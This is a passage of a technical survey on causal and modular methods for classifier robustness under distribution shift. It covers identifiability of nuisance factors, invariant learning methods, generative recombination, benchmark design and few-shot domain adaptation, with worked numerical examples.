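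A classifier can stay robust despite small departures from these conditions. Deep CAMA did so when Zhang and colleagues swapped one pair of variables in its graph, but not when they swapped many. The conditions are easiest to meet when a programmer moves or recolours finished images, as in most of the digit experiments. Using a classifier in a new hospital or country can violate several of them at once.

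### The true mechanism and the learned one

Modularity is a claim about the process that produces the data. It implies that the true p(x|y,z,m) still applies at a new value of m, but a network that has learned an approximation of this distribution may be wrong at that value.

Suppose the input is a single brightness reading, the label is 0 or 1, and M is an exposure setting. There is no Z, and the true mechanism is

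x = m² + y

The training data cover settings from 0 to 1, evenly spread, and the model fits a straight line in m for each label. The best-fitting lines are x = m − 1/6 for label 0 and x = m + 5/6 for label 1. In this range each line is off by at most 1/6, and the two lines are 1 apart in x, so a classifier that picks the label with the nearer line is right every time in training.

Now suppose the exposure is set to 2. The mechanism has not changed, so the readings are 4 for label 0 and 5 for label 1. The fitted lines predict 1.83 and 2.83. Both readings are closer to 2.83, so the classifier labels everything 1, as it does at every setting above about 1.26. A model that fitted a quadratic curve would have been right at every setting, but choosing that curve requires an assumption about the mechanism's shape, which modularity does not supply. A more flexible network could match the curve closely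 between 0 and 1 and still be wrong outside that range.

A model that fits the training distribution perfectly can still give wrong outputs after someone changes one of its parts. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies generators in which one function feeds into another. Different pairs of functions can produce exactly the same images. Similarly, a model that multiplies two numbers can learn 2 and 2 when the true values are 4 and 1, and still get the right product. If someone then adds 1 to the first number, the model gives 6 instead of the correct 5. In a toy model of this kind, Besserve and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, drifts towards equal factors whatever the true ones are.

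They also trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of faces and stretched one hidden layer at a time by half its width. Stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart but left their size mostly unchanged, as a realistic change to a face should. Stretching a finer layer distorted the images slightly after 10,000 training steps and more after another 40,000. A training penalty to keep the layers independent limited the damage. Longer training can therefore make a generator's parts less suitable for separate changes. This is a concern for deep CAMA, which updates some of its networks and keeps others fixed, although Besserve and colleagues measured image distortion, not classifier accuracy.

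### Recovering separate mechanisms from mixed data

Parascandolo and colleagues asked whether networks could discover separate mechanisms without being given a description of them. They altered half of the MNIST training images, each in one of ten ways: shifting it four pixels in one of eight directions, inverting its contrast, or adding noise. They left the other half clean. The learning program had no record of which alteration an image had undergone and no clean copy of that image.

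Ten small networks, called experts, then competed to restore the altered images. Each expert processed every image, and another network, the discriminator, scored how much each result looked like a clean digit. Only the expert with the highest score was trained further on that image. An expert that was slightly better at removing noise was therefore trained more on noisy images, while the others improved at undoing other alterations.

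In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to reverse exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert took on two alterations and another took on none. An existing digit classifier was right about 40% of the time on the altered test images and 99% on the originals. After the experts restored the images, its accuracy came close to 99%. With only 64 clean images instead of 30,000, its accuracy still reached 96%.

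The experts, trained only on digits, also worked on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. They could undo three alterations in a row when the researchers chose which experts to apply. This is good evidence that a network can learn a shift or a change of contrast as an operation independent of the object in the image. A single network with about twice as many parameters as all ten experts combined learned to reverse only the change of contrast.

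The result depended on first training the experts to copy their input unchanged. Without this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well, because one expert tended to win many kinds of image early on and the others could not catch up. The number of experts also mattered. With six experts for the ten alterations, the classifier's accuracy did not exceed 72%.

Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the data come from independent mechanisms. The data in this experiment did, because a program applied one alteration at a time to a finished image, regardless of the digit. In a photograph, however, light and pose act together and interact with the shape of the object. The experts also learned to reverse the alterations, which is not the same as learning p(x|y,z,m). They were tested on the same ten alterations used in training.

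### Whether modular models adapt better

Scherrer and colleagues tested the practical benefit of a modular model more directly. They generated artificial data sets with 10 or 20 variables and a known causal graph, then trained one small network to predict each variable. The networks had the same design in every model but different inputs. Each network received only the direct causes of its variable in the causal model, and all the other variables in the monolithic models. Other versions used only the direct effects, used both causes and effects, or learned the graph from data. The researchers then intervened on one variable in a way that had not occurred in training.

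With little training data, the causal models predicted better than the monolithic ones, and by a larger margin when the graph had more variables or fewer arrows. With 1,000 training examples, the average scores were similar. But when the intervention cut a variable off from its causes, the variable no longer carried any information about them, so the models that used effects as inputs could fail badly at predicting those causes, while the causal model was unaffected.

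However, the model that used both causes and effects had the best average score in every setting. The causal model was also weaker at predicting variables with no causes in the graph, because it could only output how common each value was. The label of a handwritten digit is such a variable, so these results do not apply directly to image classification. A causal classifier for images has to apply Bayes' rule to the learned mechanisms, an approach Scherrer and colleagues did not test.

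Their results on adaptation are more relevant to deep CAMA. When given a few examples from the new distribution, the models with a graph adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, which tended to overfit. In the causal models, most of the adjustment was in the network for the variable that had changed. With very few new examples, updating only that network helped further. Updating each network according to how badly it predicted the new data also helped. This supports the idea behind freezing most of a model during fine-tuning. But the researchers changed exactly one mechanism each time, so they assumed sparse shifts and their experiment cannot show how common such shifts are in practice.

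Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, tried a modular design on a larger scale. One copy of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 processed every input, two other copies specialized in different kinds of input, and a router chose between the specialists. A training penalty discouraged the shared copy and the specialists from encoding the same information. The tasks were abstract reasoning puzzles, written in ordinary language or in symbols, with test sets that differed from the training puzzles.

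The modular model did better than a single fine-tuned Llama 2 on four of the eight shifted test sets and worse on the other four. It averaged 66.0% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the single model. The shared copy alone averaged 71.5%, so the way the copies were combined seems to account for much of the shortfall.

The design did better when the researchers trained it on one set of puzzles and then on another. After the second round, it still solved 90.1% of the original symbolic puzzles, while a single model trained in the same order solved 37.6%. On the original puzzles in ordinary language, both forgot nearly everything; the modular model scored 8.9% and the single model 7.9%. The modular model was also more accurate on all four shifted versions of the new puzzles, averaging 65.6% against 46.0%.

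Gendron and colleagues trained only once per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The copies also did not become fully independent. Their internal states remained correlated, more so on test puzzles than in training, apparently because they all still relied on abilities from the original Llama 2. Each specialist corresponded to a puzzle format, not to a cause in a known graph. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a network into parts helps it adapt, but does not show whether parts that match the true mechanisms would do better.

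## What information separates the label from the nuisance factor

Modularity protects a classifier only if the classifier treats the right part of the input as the nuisance. The designer of a digit reader knows that position is irrelevant, but a learning algorithm can't determine this from images and labels alone, even with more examples of the same sort.

### Two worlds with identical data

In the earlier example, shape agrees with the label in 80% of images and colour in 90%, independently of each other given the label. These frequencies alone don't determine which feature is the nuisance factor. If Y is the digit a writer intended and the colour depends on which pen was at hand, colour is the nuisance factor. But the same frequencies could come from images of tickets, where Y is the team that issued the ticket. Each team prints in its own colour, with mistakes on 10% of tickets. The numeral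 shows which counter sold the ticket, and each team happens to sell 80% of its tickets at its own counter. Shape is then the nuisance factor, because its relationship to the label would change if the teams swapped counters.

For an image with shape 0 and colour 1, the intervention posteriors are

first world: p(Y=1 | shape 0, do(colour 1)) = 0.20

second world: p(Y=1 | do(shape 0), colour 1) = 0.90

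The right answer is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, yet both worlds produce the same training data. A learning procedure that uses only those data has no basis for giving different answers, so it must fail in one of the worlds once the nuisance factor changes. This applies to both ERM and a generative classifier without a graph. Either can do well on a benchmark, but only because the features it tends to rely on happen to suit that benchmark.

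Lin, Tan and colleagues ran this comparison on coloured digits in *ZIN* (2022). One data set followed Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured MNIST, in which shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85% on average. In the other, colour agreed with the label in 85% of images in both training environments, while shape agreed in 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. When the training environments within each data set are pooled, the two data sets have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In the test images, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

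| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinary classifier, assuming that the classifier relies on the spurious feature. The assumption holds in the first data set but not in the second. IRM used the real environment labels and did well on both.

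Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, another process produces the same distribution with different invariant features. To address this, they use side information, such as when or where each example was recorded, to divide the data into environments.

A causal graph does not always settle the matter either. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, use a graph in which an annotator looks at the image and writes the label, while a hidden concept influences both. They prove that p(y|do(x)), the effect of the image on the label, stays the same when the process that produces images changes. They also prove that nobody can compute it from the graph and p(x,y) alone. (If the label caused the image, as in the basic graph, setting the image from outside would leave the label alone and p(y|do(x))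 would just be p(y).)

To make the effect computable, they assume that each image divides into the factors an annotator uses, such as a bird's shape, and lower-level signals, such as patches of blue. They further assume that a network can combine the factors from one image with the signals from another and predict the label an annotator would give. Then

p(y|do(x)) = Σ_r p(r|x) Σ_x′ p(y|r,x′) · p(x′)

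where r is a learned representation of x, and x′ runs over other images. Averaging over x′ separates the bird from its usual background. Mao and colleagues report gains of up to 40% on coloured MNIST and up to 25% on Waterbirds. They acknowledge that the division of the image may not hold in every setting, and the training data cannot confirm it.

### When the causes are hidden

Colour and shape are at least visible. In a model like deep CAMA, the nuisance factor is latent, so the learner must also work out what the variable is. Suppose a digit's position z₁ and the thickness of its strokes z₂ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

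u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from them. A decoder that takes u and v, undoes the mixing and draws the digit will produce the same images with the same probabilities. But changing u alone moves the digit and thickens it. No number of unlabelled images can show that position and thickness are the real causes and u and v are not.

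In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that this problem extends beyond normal distributions. Any two or more independent latent variables with a density can be remapped one-to-one in infinitely many ways that preserve their distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. The theorem covers only independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

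They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that this structure could lead some models to the right solution.

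Deep CAMA receives labels as well as images, and the clean images are marked as clean. The mark fixes the meaning of M = 0 but not of other values. Suppose the manipulated digits move left and right equally often. A model in which M = 3 moves a 1 three pixels to the right and a 7 three pixels to the left fits these data as well as one in which M = 3 moves every digit three pixels to the right. In both models, M = 0 means a centred digit and M is independent of the label Y. But if every digit later moves to the right, M depends on Y in the first model and not in the second. The network's architecture may still favour the second model, which is simpler.

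### Information that restores identifiability

A latent variable is identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data recovers it, apart from harmless changes such as a different scale. An auxiliary variable, such as the hospital each image came from, can make this possible. Suppose the variance of z₁ is 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second, while the variance of z₂ is 1 in both. In the second hospital, u and v then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a model that treats them as independent no longer fits. If both variances had risen to 4, u and v would still be independent and the ambiguity would remain.

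*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) states the general requirement that the auxiliary variable have a sufficiently strong and diverse effect on the hidden components. If it does, and the mixing function is invertible, a suitable learner with unlimited data recovers each component up to an invertible transformation of that component alone. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) develops similar identifiability theory for the type of model that deep CAMA extends.

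Paired views are another source of this information. If two pictures show the same digit in different positions, the features they share do not include position. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) concerns pairs that engineers make by altering an image. The engineers supply the missing knowledge by choosing alterations that leave the content unchanged.

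Environments can also separate the nuisance factor directly, as *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) shows for linear data. If only the variance of the spurious features changes between two environments, the difference of the two covariance matrices is

ΔΣ = (σ₁² − σ₂²) · B·Bᵀ

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances and B describes how the spurious features enter the input. Any direction in which ΔΣ is zero is free of those features. Two environments are enough however many spurious features there are, provided the variances differ and B keeps the features distinct. Rosenfeld and colleagues had found that IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features, but this method assumes more about how the environments differ.

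How much the training environments differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a quantity γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest gap between two environments in the average value of any spurious feature. When γ is zero, the invariant features may be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. In one of their linear models, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Even a large γ is not sufficient, because environments that differ greatly in lighting may hardly differ in background.

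Invariant features may be hard to find even when the data identify them. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search recovers the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a search problem that they assume is hard. This could explain the failures of invariant learning, but that hasn't been demonstrated, because the problems are specially constructed and the hardness assumption isn't derived from established ones.

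### A theorem for a single environment

Liu and colleagues prove that one environment can be enough, even when the label and the nuisance factor are correlated in it. Their causal semantic generative model has a semantic factor s, such as an object's shape, and a variation factor v, such as its background:

p(x,y,s,v) = p(s,v) · p(x|s,v) · p(y|s)

Under their assumption of causal invariance, only p(s,v) changes between settings. The theorem has five conditions:

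1. The image is f(s,v) plus independent noise, where f is one-to-one and has bounded derivatives up to the third order.
2. The label depends on s alone, through a function g that is equally smooth and gives different label probabilities for different values of s.
3. The logarithm of p(s,v) and its first two derivatives are bounded, both in the true process and in the learned model.
4. The noise in the image is vanishingly small, or its distribution has a characteristic function that is non-zero almost everywhere, as a normal distribution does.
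5. The learned model reproduces the training distribution p(x,y) exactly.

The learned s then contains the same information as the true s and none from v. The learned v may still contain some information from s, but this doesn't harm the classifier.

The third condition rules out a world in which every desk is in a workspace and every bed is in a bedroom, where no one could tell from any data whether the label refers to the furniture or the room. If furniture and room are less tightly linked, a model that mixes the room into s infers s less precisely and predicts the label less well, so it cannot fit the data perfectly. The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues does not apply to the theorem, because only s affects the label, so the two factors are not interchangeable.

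The same assumption excludes the coloured digits, where colour depends on the label and so carries information about it that shape lacks. In Liu and colleagues' graph, the label affects nothing, and v adds no information about the label once s is known. A model of this type could fit the coloured digits only by including colour in s. The second condition is also restrictive. With two classes, g maps s to a single probability, so s can have only one dimension, but an object's shape has many.

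The model's results are more modest on photographs than on shifted digits. Liu and colleagues used PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. The version with an independent prior scored 84.6% on cartoons and 88.6% on art, compared with 77.9% and 88.1% for ordinary training. A variant that did not separate s from v did worse in every test, which suggests that the separation contributes to the gain.

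### Generators with structure built in

Designers can also write the missing knowledge into an image generator. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use three networks that produce a shape mask m, an object texture f and a background b. A fixed formula combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the texture appears inside the mask and the background outside it. During training, all three networks receive the same label. Afterwards, each can receive a different one, which yields images such as an ostrich with a strawberry's texture on an underwater background. A classifier then trains on real images and these recombined ones, which are labeled by shape.

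The experiments used three versions of MNIST in which colour or texture indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. The third version, Wildlife MNIST, uses textures for both the digits and the backgrounds. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
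| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Ordinary generated images hardly help because they repeat the correlations in the training set. None of the recombined digits had appeared in training, so the improvement comes from the built-in structure and the decision to use the shape's label. In the ticket example, a designer could use the texture's label instead.

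On ImageNet, the generator also needed networks pretrained to create images and to find the main object in a picture. Recombined images reduced the drop in accuracy caused by random backgrounds from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. But accuracy with random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%, and accuracy on the original images fell from 95.6% to 94.2%. Sauer and Geiger note that the method assumes a known causal structure and a clear division between object and background, which medical images often lack.

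Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, build in less information about the nuisance factor. They find the directions that account for most of the variation in the internal features of BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. Moving along one of these directions changes the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every class. They generate images by moving random distances along these directions regardless of class, which weakens the link between label and nuisance factor. They then train a classifier on both the generated images and real ones.

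They tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that avoids the usual viewpoints and backgrounds. Their best ResNet-152 scored 39.4%, compared with a published 30.0%. But rotating the training images and varying their colours had already raised the same network to 37.4%, so steering the generator added only about 2 points. Unsteered samples from BigGAN gave 36.4%. The benefit was clearer on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, where a smaller network's error score fell from 87.2 to 74.7 with steering and to 86.5 without it. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images did not fall.

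The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It starts from the bounds

p(x,y) ≤ p(y|do(x)) ≤ p(x,y) + 1 − p(x)

and favours interventions that narrow them. Any particular photograph has a tiny probability, however, so the bounds are close to 0 and 1 and allow almost any answer. The practical assumption is that steering leaves the object's identity alone, and it helps only with nuisance factors that the generator has learned to vary.

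### Environment labels and recorded interventions

More recent methods put the extra information into the training objective. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) assumes that the label and the environment both cause the input. Its method, ACIA, first learns features that reflect both causes, then derives a second set that should be independent of the environment given the label. This independence requirement is Veitch and colleagues' anticausal condition with the environment in place of M.

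As written, the invariance penalty averages over the labels before comparing environments, so it can miss a feature that depends on the environment. For example, suppose red is coded as +1 and green as −1, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other. The average colour is then 0.8 for one label and −0.8 for the other in the first environment, and 0.6 and −0.6 in the second. If the labels are equally common, both environments average zero and so does the penalty, even though the average colour for each label differs between them. Comparing the environments separately for each label would fix this, and the description of the implementation suggests that the program may do so.

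On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, ACIA scored 84.4%, while the best of ten other methods scored 65.5%. The ten did not include ordinary training (ERM). Li and colleagues' ResNets had reached 78.3% at a new hospital with ERM, so ACIA's gain over ordinary training may be nearer 6 points than 19. ACIA scored 99.2% on coloured digits, but these must be an easier version of the original coloured MNIST, where random label errors limit a classifier that relies on shape to 75% accuracy.

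Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, use interventional examples, in which someone has set the nuisance factor directly. Even if the label normally influences the nuisance factor, the two are independent in these examples, so the features for predicting one should be independent of the features for predicting the other. Their method, RepLIn, penalizes any dependence between the two sets of features, but only on the interventional examples.

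Independence alone does not show which features belong to which variable, because the two sets of features would still be independent if they were swapped. For linear models, Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that prediction errors rule out the swap when interventional examples make up a large enough share of the data. If M is normally twice the label's value, one of their conditions requires at least half the data to be interventional. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and smaller shares worked in their experiments.

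An experiment on an artificial task with two binary variables measured how well each method predicted the first variable after an intervention on the second. The table shows accuracy for different shares of interventional examples. Resampling means drawing these examples more often in training.

| Method | 50% interventional | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| ERM with resampling | 73.7% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
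| Group DRO | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn with resampling | 88.5% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

With few interventional examples, RepLIn needs resampling to beat the other methods. In one test on a larger graph with five variables, it reached about 95% when half the examples were interventional, compared with 80% for ERM with resampling. When only 10% were interventional, RepLIn did slightly worse than ERM with resampling. RepLIn also requires a record of which examples are interventional, which variable someone set and what normally causes that variable.

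### What each method needs

The next table compares these methods with those from earlier sections. The last column shows whether each method's assumptions address diversity shift (the nuisance factor takes new values) or correlation shift (its link with the label changes). A method can still fail under the shift listed for it.

| Method | Information beyond inputs and labels | What it holds invariant | Shift it addresses |
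|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all features | None | Nothing by design | Neither specifically |
| Generative classifier without a graph | None | p(x\|y), when only label frequencies change | Neither specifically |
| Deep CAMA | Causal graph and a mark on clean images | p(x\|y,z,m) | Mainly diversity |
| IRM | Environment labels | Average label given the features | Correlation |
| Counterfactual invariance penalty | Record of M and the causal direction | Predictions when M alone changes | Correlation |
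| Causal semantic generative model | Causal graph and limits on the noise and prior | p(x\|s,v) and p(y\|s) | Correlation |
| Counterfactual generative network | Hand-built shape, texture and background | Label of the shape under any texture or background | Correlation |
| Generative interventions | Pretrained generator and directions that spare the label | Label under steering | Both, for factors the generator can vary |
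| ACIA | Environment labels and an anticausal graph | Features given the label | Mainly correlation |
| RepLIn | Interventional examples with known targets and causes | Independence of the two sets of features after an intervention | Correlation |

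## Which shifts reward causal structure, and what data from the new setting adds

A designer who can separate shape from colour still has to decide whether the classifier should ignore colour. That depends on how much the link between colour and label is likely to change, and on whether the classifier can adjust to data from the new setting.

### Where ignoring a shortcut begins to pay

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out exact thresholds for a classifier with two features. Each feature takes two values and agrees with the label some of the time, independently of the other given the label. A feature that agrees with the label in a share a of examples has correlation 2a − 1 with it. Let γ be the correlation of the invariant feature, and let ρ_train and ρ_test be the correlations of the shortcut in training and in the new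 setting. Then:

- Ordinary training follows the shortcut whenever the features disagree if ρ_train > γ.
- Following the shortcut is worse than following the invariant feature only if ρ_test < γ.
- It is worse than guessing only if ρ_test < 0.

Li set γ to 0.55 and ρ_train to 0.80, so training favours the shortcut. In a new setting where ρ_test is 0.70, the shortcut mislabels 15% of examples and the invariant feature mislabels 22.5%. Where ρ_test is −0.30, the shortcut's error rises to 65%, while the invariant feature's stays at 22.5%. The invariant feature therefore has the lower worst-case error across these two kinds of setting. It has the lower average error only if ρ_test is −0.30 in more than 15% of future settings and 0.70 in the rest.

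The model also shows that a shortcut in the training data need not cause errors. If the invariant feature always matches the label, ordinary training gives the shortcut some weight, but less than it gives the invariant feature, and the classifier is right in every setting.

Sometimes the intended use makes the shift certain. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to look for the tube. The patients who most need the classifier have no diagnosis yet and therefore no tube. Nobody has to estimate how often the correlation will fail, and average accuracy is the wrong target because a missed case is so dangerous.

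Large pretrained models can also become less accurate on ordinary examples when they are trained to resist shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading correlations. As the share of misleading examples grew, both models became more accurate on test examples with types of misleading correlation absent from training, but less accurate on ordinary ones.

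### Benchmarks where the shortcut keeps working

On most benchmarks for distribution shift, classifiers that do better on the training distribution also do better outside it, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these benchmarks do not contain the shifts they are supposed to test, so the pattern does not show that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

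The earlier example, in which shape is right 80% of the time in training and colour 90%, shows how this can happen. Suppose several classifiers differ only in w, the share of images with conflicting shape and colour on which they follow colour. Their training accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10w. If colour agrees with the label in 85% of images in the new setting, their accuracy there is 0.80 + 0.05w, so both accuracies rise with w. If colour agrees in only 10%, their accuracy there is 0.80 − 0.70w, and the classifiers that did best in training do worst. A benchmark with the milder shift would give the top rank to the classifier that relies most on colour.

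*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), gives a condition for a useful test. Outside the training distribution, the spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the example, "weak enough" means that colour agrees with the label less often than shape does. In both papers, benchmarks that meet the condition do not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

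The later paper checked image data sets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. They also warn against averaging results across data sets, because the average can hide the few that test for shortcuts.

Averaging over environments within one data set can do the same. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that, on coloured MNIST, ordinary methods failed only when the environment with reversed colours was left out of training. Adding another training environment with the usual colours did not solve the problem, but adding one with reversed colours brought the worst result much closer to the others. Whether a test environment is difficult therefore depends on what the training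 environments cover.

Calling a benchmark "misspecified" assumes that its purpose is to expose shortcuts. If the purpose is instead to measure how often natural shifts do harm, accuracy on the line is still evidence that they often don't, at least in the data people have collected. The tabular study in which models with all features did best on 16 tasks is further evidence of this.

Good overall accuracy can conceal failures on part of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for groups of test examples in which higher accuracy in training predicted lower accuracy in the new setting. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Finding some such groups is not surprising, since the search selects for this property. The size of the groups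 and the similarity in content among their members are better evidence of a real problem.

A negative relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy in the new setting does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to produce this relation. A classifier that memorizes the wrong labels scores better on the training distribution but becomes more sensitive to the irrelevant features. Someone choosing a benchmark therefore has to check how the shortcut's correlation with the label changes between settings, as well as how the two accuracies are related.

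Even a suitable benchmark may show only a small advantage for specialized methods. Zhou and colleagues argue that these methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as in coloured MNIST, and less well under the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed. In their version of coloured MNIST, with 500 training examples, accuracy in the new environment was 69.0% for ERM, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a model trained on grey images. With 2,000 examples, it was 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. The extra data raised ERM's accuracy by 21 points, while switching from ERM to IRM at 500 examples raised accuracy by only 3. The scores at 2,000 examples are above the limit that label noise sets in the original data set, and without that noise a larger sample lets ERM rely more on shape.

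### A few labelled examples

A worst-case guarantee is most valuable when nobody knows anything about the new setting. With even a few labelled examples from that setting, the aim is to do well there in particular. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much causal knowledge helps in that case in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They consider linear regression with many labelled examples from a source distribution and a few from the target distribution.

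In the paper's introductory example, a classifier predicts skin cancer from two of its causes and two of its symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom is affected. A model that uses only the causes is safe in either case. Adding the other symptom improves the model if that symptom is unaffected, but makes it unreliable otherwise. Causal knowledge therefore narrows the choice to a few candidate models but doesn't determine which one to use.

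In a numerical example, the label is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the label plus its own noise. All noise has variance 1. The sum of the causes and the two symptoms are then three equally noisy readings of the label, so the best source model averages them, with a squared error of 1/3. In the target population, the causes shift by t and the first symptom is t higher for any given label, while the second symptom keeps its mechanism. The change in the first symptom raises the average by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the squared error. The shift in the causes adds no error because the label moves with them.

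| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

The model with all features beats the best invariant model until t reaches √(3/2), or about 1.22, and beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.45. Its error then keeps growing without limit as t increases. Guaranteeing a model's performance at every t requires giving up some accuracy at small shifts to prevent large errors at large ones.

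Comparing training environments may not reveal that a model will fail in the target. If there are two source environments and only the first cause differs between them, the relation between the label and the full set of features is the same in both, so IRM and Group DRO select the model that uses all features. Invariant causal prediction returns only the first cause, and the error of a model based on that cause alone is also unbounded, because the second cause shifts in the target.

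Kostin and colleagues therefore use the target examples to choose. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Fit a regression to half of the target examples and discard any candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If no candidate survives, use this regression.
2. Combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average using the other half of the target examples. Drop the candidates that are too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

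The first stage ensures that the result is never much worse than training on the target examples alone. How well the second stage works depends on the risk margins, which are the gaps in target error between the best candidate and each of the others. With K candidates and n target examples, the procedure can match the best candidate if the margins are at least about

log(K) / n

This holds up to a constant factor, and requires plenty of source data and a best candidate whose error is close to the minimum. The number of target examples must also grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. With 8 candidates and 100 target examples, the threshold is about 0.02. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require a margin of about √(log(K)/n), where K is the number of candidates and n is the number of target examples. With the same numbers, that margin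 is about 0.14.

A lower bound shows that no method can avoid this dependence on the margin. Suppose two candidates are separated by a margin Δ and source data is unlimited. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then for some distributions any method that picks one candidate has a fixed chance of picking the worse one. A method that blends the candidates, or ignores them, has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8. The two bounds agree for two candidates, but Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log(K) is necessary for larger collections.

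The lower bound does limited harm, because when a margin is too small to detect, a wrong choice adds little error. In the table, the choice is hardest near t = 1, where a wrong choice adds only 0.06 to the error. Simulations with 4 target examples showed the same pattern. The procedure did well at small and large shifts, but at medium shifts its error rose above that of the invariant model, and rose further when there were more candidates. With 8 target examples, the excess error was much smaller. At large shifts, the procedure found the best invariant model even when it started from all 16 subsets of the features, with no causal knowledge. So causal knowledge saved the most data at medium shifts, where a shorter list of candidates made up for having few examples.

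Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on sensor readings from the light tunnel, whose causal graph is known. They used three source environments with 10,000 examples each and a target in which an intervention caused a strong shift. The ordinary source model had the largest error. Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, did better. The new procedure had a low error with few target examples, and it began to outperform picking the best-scoring candidate as the number of examples grew.

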